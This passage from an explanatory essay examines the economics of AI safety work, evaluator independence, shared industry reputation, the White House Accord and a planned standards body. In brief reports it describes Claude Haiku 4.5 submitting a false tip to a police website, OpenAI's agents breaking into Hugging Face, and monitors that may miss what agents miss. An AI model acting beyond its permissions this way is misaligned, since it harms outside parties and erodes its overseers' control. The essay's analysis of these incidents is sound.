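These results assume that the vendor leaves its bounty unchanged. In the main example, a vendor that keeps adjusting the bounty never gains from the hurdle, because it could reduce reports by paying less. The model also assumes that researchers and attackers look for the same flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite evidence that the two groups' discoveries overlap by less than 1% over 90 days but by about 40% over fourteen years, so the danger from losing researchers may be slow to appear.

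The model's biggest limitation is that it omits junk reports, which are the reason for the hurdles. In the example of the 200 reports, a hurdle that drives away half of the real reports and 140 of the 180 worthless ones leaves 50, and the reviewer finds 10 flaws instead of 5. The same hurdle would do harm in a quiet week with only 50 reports, because losing half of the real ones would reduce the number of flaws found from 20 to 10.

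Vendors can sometimes tell from their own records whether a rule helped, because the additional flaws attackers can exploit are at most the severe ones that researchers stopped reporting. For example, a rule might save a vendor $100,000 but lead researchers to submit three fewer valid severe reports. If each breach costs $30,000, the added damage is at most $90,000, so the rule was worthwhile. If each breach costs $300,000, the added damage could be as high as $900,000, so the vendor can't tell from this calculation whether the rule was worthwhile.

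### Who employs safety researchers

In September 2025, organisations devoted to AI safety employed roughly 1,100 full-time staff. About 620 did technical work, and the others worked on policy, governance and advocacy. Of the 1,100, around 180 worked at universities, 135 at government bodies and 110 at leading developers. Most of the rest worked for nonprofits.

These are rough estimates, and the one for developers looks much too low. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* puts the count from Parmy Olson's March 2026 column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, at about 373 people working on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. With that figure, developers would employ about a quarter of the field rather than a tenth. Neither count uses a settled definition of safety work, and researchers who spend only part of their time on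 safety are easy to miss.

Demand for AI safety workers is rising quickly. Job advertisements related to AI safety on LinkedIn rose by 91% in a year, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026). The highest-paying advertisements offered $325,000 for a data scientist on OpenAI's safety team and $285,000 for an analyst at Anthropic who enforces its usage policies.

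The salary gap between developers and the best-funded nonprofits seems small. METR offers up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. But METR can't offer shares, which may be worth a great deal at a company like Anthropic that has recently gone public. METR had 35 staff in August, and its founder, Beth Barnes, says it can raise the money it needs but is limited by the supply of talent.

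If 100 people can do a job and employers want 150, higher pay moves people from one employer to another but leaves 50 posts empty until others learn the work. Higher pay also doesn't guarantee that people go where they are most useful. Suppose a researcher could produce $2 million of public benefit by auditing models, or $800,000 of product improvements at a developer. An auditing firm that receives a quarter of the benefit as revenue can pay at most $500,000, so a developer offering $700,000 hires the researcher.

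Some people turn down higher-paying jobs at AI companies. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that as these companies draw professors and students away from universities, society may lose the expertise to govern what the companies build.

### Evaluators with ties to the companies

The shortage is most severe among outside evaluators, and new laws could make it worse. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require annual compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. Anthropic's arrangement with METR involves six METR staff, so five developers with the same arrangement would need 30. That is nearly as many people as METR employed in August, including those who don't evaluate models.

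In such a small field, the people qualified to judge a company often know the people who work there. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee has also left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies, and critics have objected to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.

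None of this shows that the investigation was biased. AI companies and safety officials answer that the field has always been close-knit, and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to evaluating its models. Excluding everyone with ties to a company would also shrink the pool of qualified evaluators. If 12 of 30 have such ties, a strict rule would remove 40% of them, in addition to anyone excluded by a ban on working at two labs. Disclosing the ties and having someone without them review the conclusions would keep more evaluators available.

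Reviewers from outside this circle have their own drawbacks. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, which would expose each company's secrets to its competitors. Consulting firms such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients, so they could supply more reviewers, but they too would depend on fees.

### Crowding into the same topics

Researchers may also be working on the wrong questions, because unsolved problems can be a common-pool resource, like fish. In a simple example, six researchers choose between two topics. The popular topic yields 30 units of useful results once three people work on it, and any more people only duplicate their work. The neglected topic yields 4 units for each person who works on it. If all six choose the popular topic and share the credit equally, each gets 5 units, so nobody gains by switching alone. But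 if three of them switched, the total would rise from 30 to 42.

Bug hunting provides some evidence of this. One of the problems Stenberg's slides list for curl is duplicate reports, which occur because several people run the same AI tools on the same code. Zrahia and colleagues, cited by Oyama and colleagues, found that duplicate reports rose disproportionately when more researchers joined a bounty platform during the pandemic.

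The evidence of overcrowding is much weaker for safety research as a whole. In the 2025 count, about 120 of the 620 technical staff worked at organisations focused on interpretability, and about 8 at those focused on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed agents. Interpretability may offer more good problems, so its larger share doesn't necessarily mean it is overcrowded. Duplication is also more useful in research than in bug reporting, because a result is more credible when two teams reach it independently.

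### What AI takes over and what stays scarce

If AI systems could do safety research themselves, the number of human researchers would matter less. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic estimates its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese summary, the figure is for August 2026 and was below 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises, and it did none of the tasks fully autonomously.

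The estimate comes from about 15,000 tasks in the company's internal records. Claude studied how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model graded how automated each task was, so errors in the models' judgement could affect the figure. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to have outside evaluators monitor such measurements.

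If that 26% took people no time and the rest took as long as before, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much work (1/0.74). The real gain could be smaller, because people still supervise, or larger, because Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work. But these figures cover AI development in general, not safety research.

Judgement is still scarce. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of METR's tests of public models on tasks relevant to AI research. One task was to design new evaluations, which is a central part of safety work. METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

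One likely reason is that developers can train models by trial and error most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. These results may not last, since models are improving quickly and the leading companies have stronger, unreleased ones.

As AI does more work, human attention for checking it becomes scarcer. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week, and about 50 of the highest-priority ones go to people for review. This is a sensible way to ration attention if the system ranks transcripts well, but if it misses the same problems as the agents, the most dangerous transcripts may never reach a person.

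AI researchers also need chips, but Anthropic notes that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model. Compute should therefore constrain safety work less than judgement or checking does, at least until safety teams run thousands of agents.

### Fees, filters and training

The platforms' rules fall on different groups of honest reporters, as the examples that Oyama and colleagues collected illustrate.

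| Rule | Example | Honest reporters it can keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Cantina keeps it for spam and refunds it for good-faith reports | People who can't spare the money |
| Cap | Immunefi allows new researchers one report a day until their first paid one | Newcomers with several findings |
| Reputation score | The Node.js programme blocks new researchers who have none | Newcomers of any ability |
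| Proof | GitHub requires a working demonstration | People who can't demonstrate a flaw without attacking someone |

Deposits are better than flat fees where reports earn rewards. A junk report with a 1% chance of earning $1,000 is worth $10 on average to its sender, so either a $20 fee or a $20 deposit would make it unprofitable. But the fee would cost every honest reporter $20, while the deposit would cost them $1 on average if the platform wrongly kept it 5% of the time. Where reports are unpaid, even a small charge could drive volunteers away.

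Reputation scores cost reporters no money, but they favour people who are already established. Google's higher rewards attracted a small group of very productive newcomers, and a reputation rule like Node.js's would have shut them out.

An accurate filter can do better than any of these. In the flood of 200 reports, a filter that passes 90% of the real reports and 10% of the junk leaves 18 of each. The reviewer finds 18 flaws instead of 5 and still has time to check 14 of the rejected reports, which helps show how often the filter is wrong. Three quarters of the maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey already use AI to help vet submissions. But a filter can't solve the shortage of reviewers when there are too many good reports to check.

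Training more reviewers can increase the number of reports that get checked. If a reviewer who checks 50 reports a week spends half of each week for a month teaching a colleague, 100 reports go unchecked. Once the colleague can also check 50 a week, they make up the loss in two weeks. In AI safety, however, the people who could teach are scarce. More than 2,000 people were due to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, more than the whole field employed in 2025, but many employers want people who can already work without supervision.

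Employers also have a reason to train too few people, because a trained researcher can leave for an employer that pays more. Donors, governments or a levy on developers could pay for supervised posts that no single employer would fund. Someone still has to do the audits in the meantime, and US representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a bill under which the government would do some of them while independent auditors build up their staff.

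## Public trust shared by an industry

Most people will never read an audit of an AI developer. They judge developers by what they hear in the news, and many can't tell one developer from another. When one company's chatbot gives dangerous advice, people may decide that all chatbots are dangerous, and other companies can lose customers or face stricter rules.

In 2002 Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called this kind of shared reputation a reputation commons. Firms share one when the public can't tell them apart, so any one of them can damage it. Firms can also share a punishment. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) gives the example of toxic waste dumps in the United States. The government couldn't tell which chemical companies had contributed to them, so it charged all chemical producers a fee for the clean-up.

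### Trust in a company, an industry and a warning

Trust in one company is close to a private good, because rivals can't use its name and it gets most of the benefit of its own good record. Trust in the industry as a whole is a common-pool resource. Anyone who sells AI can benefit from it, including a newcomer that has done nothing to earn it, and each broken promise makes the public trust the other companies less.

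Safety claims and warnings of danger also depend on trust, but on different kinds of trust. Customers who have heard several false assurances will doubt the next one even if it is true, and people who have heard several false alarms will ignore a real one. If a model does something its developer had called very unlikely, that one incident gives people less reason to believe the developer's assurances and more reason to believe its critics. A survey that measures only general trust in AI could miss both changes.

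### What sharing a reputation does to incentives

Suppose five developers share a reputation, and a failure at any of them costs each one 10 in lost business. One developer can pay 4 for a precaution that cuts its own chance of failure from 30% to 10%. The precaution would save that developer only 2 on average, which is less than it costs, although it would save the five together 10. If the public blamed only the developer responsible, and that developer lost the whole 50, the precaution would save it 10 on average and be worth buying.

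The same logic applies to overstated claims. Suppose an exaggerated safety claim gains a developer 3 in sales but lowers the credibility of all five developers by 1 each. A developer is then 2 better off if it exaggerates than if it doesn't, whatever the others do. But if all five exaggerate, each gains 3 and loses 5, which leaves it 2 worse off than if none had.

Developers will probably also do too little to maintain public trust, because candid incident reports and patient explanations make people more willing to trust every developer, not just the one that offers them. Careful firms may not be able to make up for a careless one. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a case study of European chlorine companies, argues that industry reputation is increasingly a weakest-link good, meaning that its level depends on the worst performer.

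Careful firms therefore have a reason to set themselves apart, for instance with a certificate. Suppose a certificate brings in extra business worth 6, and meeting its requirements costs a careful firm 4 and a careless firm 9. Only careful firms will apply, so customers can use the certificate to identify them. If nobody inspects the applicants, however, a careless firm may be able to get the certificate for 1, in which case every firm applies and customers learn nothing from it.

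Barnett and King list what such a signal needs: requirements that poor performers can't afford to meet, enough reward for good performers to join, a credible check (usually by an outside auditor), and a public that can reward or punish individual firms. The last condition matters because a certificate does little for a company if regulators still treat the whole industry alike.

A firm that sets itself apart from its rivals can also damage the reputation they share. *Managing Industry Reputation* (Winn, MacDonald and Zietsma, 2008) describes a tension between firms' collective and competitive strategies. An AI developer that advertises its caution by pointing to a rival's accident also reminds customers that AI causes accidents.

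However, a company can also benefit from a rival's trouble. *Banks' Reputation Commons* cites a study of American brewing in which breweries multiplied in neighbouring states after one state prohibited alcohol. But prohibition in too many nearby areas held down the number of local breweries, because people began to doubt that brewing was legitimate. An AI developer might likewise gain customers after a competitor's first incident but lose them after many incidents across the industry.

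### When a loss of trust is deserved

AI companies see public trust as something to protect, but the public's interest is in trusting only the developers that deserve it. A fall in trust after a failure may therefore be appropriate.

Suppose all developers use the same methods, and the public thinks these are equally likely to be sound or flawed. Each developer has a 5% chance of a serious incident in a year if the methods are sound, and a 20% chance if they are flawed. After an incident at one developer, the public's estimate of the chance that the methods are flawed rises from 50% to 80%, and its estimate of the chance of an incident at any other developer rises from 12.5% to 17%. The other developers lose trust even though they did nothing to cause the incident, and this loss is justified because they rely on the same methods.

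If an incident was caused by one company's careless configuration of a test, the public has much less reason to change its mind about other companies. How much distrust should spread to them therefore depends on the cause, which outsiders often learn late or never. Less spread is an improvement if people have learned to tell firms apart, but not if they have dropped a justified worry because of advertising.

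### Chemical accidents and share prices

Researchers have measured how one company's recall affects its rivals in older industries. Barnett and King cite a study in which a drug recall by one company lowered the combined share value of 50 rivals by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler announced a recall, General Motors lost more share value than the company recalling its cars.

Their own study concerns the chemical industry. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Insurers became reluctant to cover anything involving chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public. In 1989, the American industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, writes that member companies hoped to improve the industry's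 reputation by dealing with environmental and safety concerns voluntarily. The companies gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising.

To see whether the programme made a difference, Barnett and King searched newspapers for accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. They excluded Bhopal, accidents that hurt nobody and accidents that coincided with other company news, which left 92. They studied 735 firms with chemical operations. After each accident, they measured how far the other firms' share prices had moved from their expected values within five days.

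| Period | Average loss to other firms in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

The middle figure is large. The firms that had the accidents lost only about 1% on average over the whole period.

The improvement came from members' accidents doing less harm to other firms. Before the programme, an accident at a member of the trade association cost other firms about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident elsewhere, and afterwards this difference disappeared. Members were no better protected than non-members from other firms' accidents. Contrary to the simple theory of free-riding, they had paid for a benefit that the whole industry received. Barnett and King can't explain why. One possible reason is that chemical companies buy from one another and can put pressure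 on their suppliers, but the evidence for this is anecdotal.

The estimate for the years before Bhopal is uncertain because only about 4% of the observations come from those years. Something else may also have changed around 1990. Barnett and King did test whether concern simply faded over time after Bhopal, and found no sign that it had.

### Self-regulation with and without penalties

Responsible Care looks much less effective at making companies behave better. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared the pollution of members and non-members, using the reports that American plants file on their toxic emissions. According to Barnett and King's summary, members did not reduce their pollution any faster than non-members.

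Together, the two studies suggest that the programme repaired the industry's reputation without making its plants cleaner. This doesn't prove that the public was fooled, since pollution and accidents are different things and some of the outreach was informative. A city manager who toured an Exxon plant, for example, said he hadn't known how much testing and monitoring went on there. Still, a better reputation without cleaner plants should trouble anyone who wants public trust to track performance.

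The programme had no outside certification and relied largely on members' self-reports. The trade association rarely or never punished members, partly because competition law restricts what such an association can do to them and partly because it wanted to keep them. Suppose real improvements cost a firm 8 and the paperwork costs 1. Without inspections, a firm that does only the paperwork saves 7 and enjoys the same reputation. New leaders later disciplined some lax members, reportedly after articles had suggested that the programme wasn't reducing pollution.

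The American nuclear industry took a stricter approach after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, as Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the operators set up, said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". His fear was reasonable, since according to Barnett and King, regulators had not approved a single new nuclear plant in the United States between the accident and 2008.

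The institute inspects and grades plants, and the operators' chief executives learn how their peers have done. Rees attributes much of the institute's influence to the federal regulator's power to shut a plant down. A poor grade is therefore both embarrassing and a sign that the regulator may intervene.

Rees's book is a detailed history of one industry. It can't isolate the effect of the inspections, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. Most nuclear operators sold electricity in separate regions and had little to lose by helping one another, whereas AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers.

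### What polls on AI measure

Americans are wary of AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said development was too fast, and only 8% said it was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each.

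These figures measure the level of public opinion, not how much one developer's mistakes reduce trust in the others. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may trust one developer and distrust another. Opinion could also be this negative for reasons unrelated to any developer's mistakes, such as fear of losing a job.

An experiment could measure the spillover directly by showing half of a random sample a news report about an incident at one developer, then asking everyone how much they trust a second developer. If 42% of those who saw the report trusted the second developer, compared with 50% of those who didn't, the spillover would be eight percentage points. Varying the cause described in the report would help show whether people spread the blame more widely when developers share the flaw.

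Share prices would be harder to use as a measure of public trust in AI developers than they were for chemical companies. Few leading AI developers have shares of their own on the stock market. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so a fall in trust in their AI models might barely move their share prices.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions on real websites. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in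 detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Because the direct harm was small, this case is a good test of how blame spreads. The police know that Anthropic was responsible, so they can blame it alone. But a website that receives a false tip usually can't tell whose AI system sent it. If police departments respond by blocking every automated visitor, all developers will be penalized, much as all chemical producers paid for the waste dumps. If they only ask Anthropic to be more careful, most of the burden will fall on Anthropic. It isn't clear from the news reports which of these happened.

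Disclosing the case also put Anthropic's name in the headlines. A rival that has never searched its records may look safer than a company that searched and published what it found. This discourages the candour that the industry's reputation depends on, unless customers learn to give companies credit for prompt disclosure, which is harder when the disclosure follows a two-month delay.

### The White House Accord

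On September 29, 2026, President Trump published what he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the six companies that signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The document itself has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four layers of controls and audits:

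1. The company monitors its models during training and use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

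The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update standards, and the text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The framework is more concrete than a general promise to be responsible. Its first layer would cover a case like the false police tip, and its second might have shortened the delay. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

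The stated purpose is to give companies, customers and the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended". But none of the four layers requires publishing the auditors' findings. The public can see who signed, but a careless company can sign as easily as a careful one. Without published findings, customers can't tell the six apart any better than before, so the reputation stays shared.

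None of the layers includes a penalty either. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He also said he would name someone to oversee it and suggested that a committee of about ten would watch over the whole enterprise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the same day that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

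That leaves embarrassment as the main penalty. A company that skips its audits breaks a public promise, and journalists or shareholders may notice. The penalty works best when the public can tell which company broke its promise. Otherwise the embarrassment falls on all six, and the offender bears only part of it, as in the example of the shared precaution.

The accord does little to shut out competitors, because it places no duties on companies that haven't signed and any developer could adopt the same four layers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start that the whole industry could join, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). However, an accident at a developer that never signed could still damage trust in the six that did.

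### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a more ambitious plan. They hope to launch a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, the body would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its planners haven't decided whether it should also run tests itself.

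The plan gained urgency after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. As with Bhopal, a crisis helped prompt self-regulation, but this time much faster. The companies originally wanted a body with federal oversight. According to 李, that effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry first.

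Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the planned authority is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf, and that nobody has set out the new body's enforcement powers. This is a large omission, because FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business, and a federal agency supervises it. Without those features, the new body would be closer to Responsible Care.

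| Scheme | Who checks | What can happen to a company that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in its early years | Mostly the companies themselves | Little or nothing |
| Nuclear operators' institute | The institute's inspectors, with a federal regulator behind them | A poor grade that its peers can see, and possible closure by the regulator |
| White House Accord | Internal teams and an outside auditor | Embarrassment, if the public finds out |
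| Standards Authority | Auditors that it certifies, if the plan goes ahead | Undecided |

A voluntary body can refuse a certificate or expel a member, but the company can keep selling its models. Expulsion would hurt the company only if customers, insurers or governments insisted on certification. Such a requirement would also let the body shut out competitors. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%, even though its model might be no more dangerous than the larger developer's.

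Under the current plan, outsiders such as Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to face the first round of evaluations, so they would avoid the cost for now. But the body would decide which models are capable enough to need evaluation, and it could bring these developers in later. 李 reports a concern that open-source developers in particular could struggle to take part in writing standards they may eventually have to meet.

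Auditors could have a similar problem. The planners have discussed Beth Barnes, METR's founder, as a possible scientific adviser, although they had not yet approached everyone on their list. If she advised a body that certifies auditors, that body would need someone else to judge applications from METR and its competitors.

Competition law makes it harder for an industry to police its own members. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They have reason to be suspicious, since safety talks could turn into agreements about release dates. But competition law also caused some of Responsible Care's weakness by limiting how far the chemical industry could punish its members. A narrow exemption, covering only penalties that a public agency has to approve, would partly address both concerns.

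Relying on the courts alone means that enforcement comes after the harm, as Hovenkamp (2026) points out in *Antitrust and AI’s Threat to Humanity*. He is discussing the view of Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that existing law can deal with dangerous AI products. If such enforcement were effective, he argues, it would be hard to see why so many organisations set standards in advance for everything from building materials to electrical goods.

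Whether the new body maintains trust or protects its founders will depend on details the founders haven't settled. The body would be more convincing if any developer could earn a certificate on the same terms, if people outside the three companies set the thresholds, and if it published failures as well as passes. The founders would find publishing failures hardest to accept, because the first ones might be their own.
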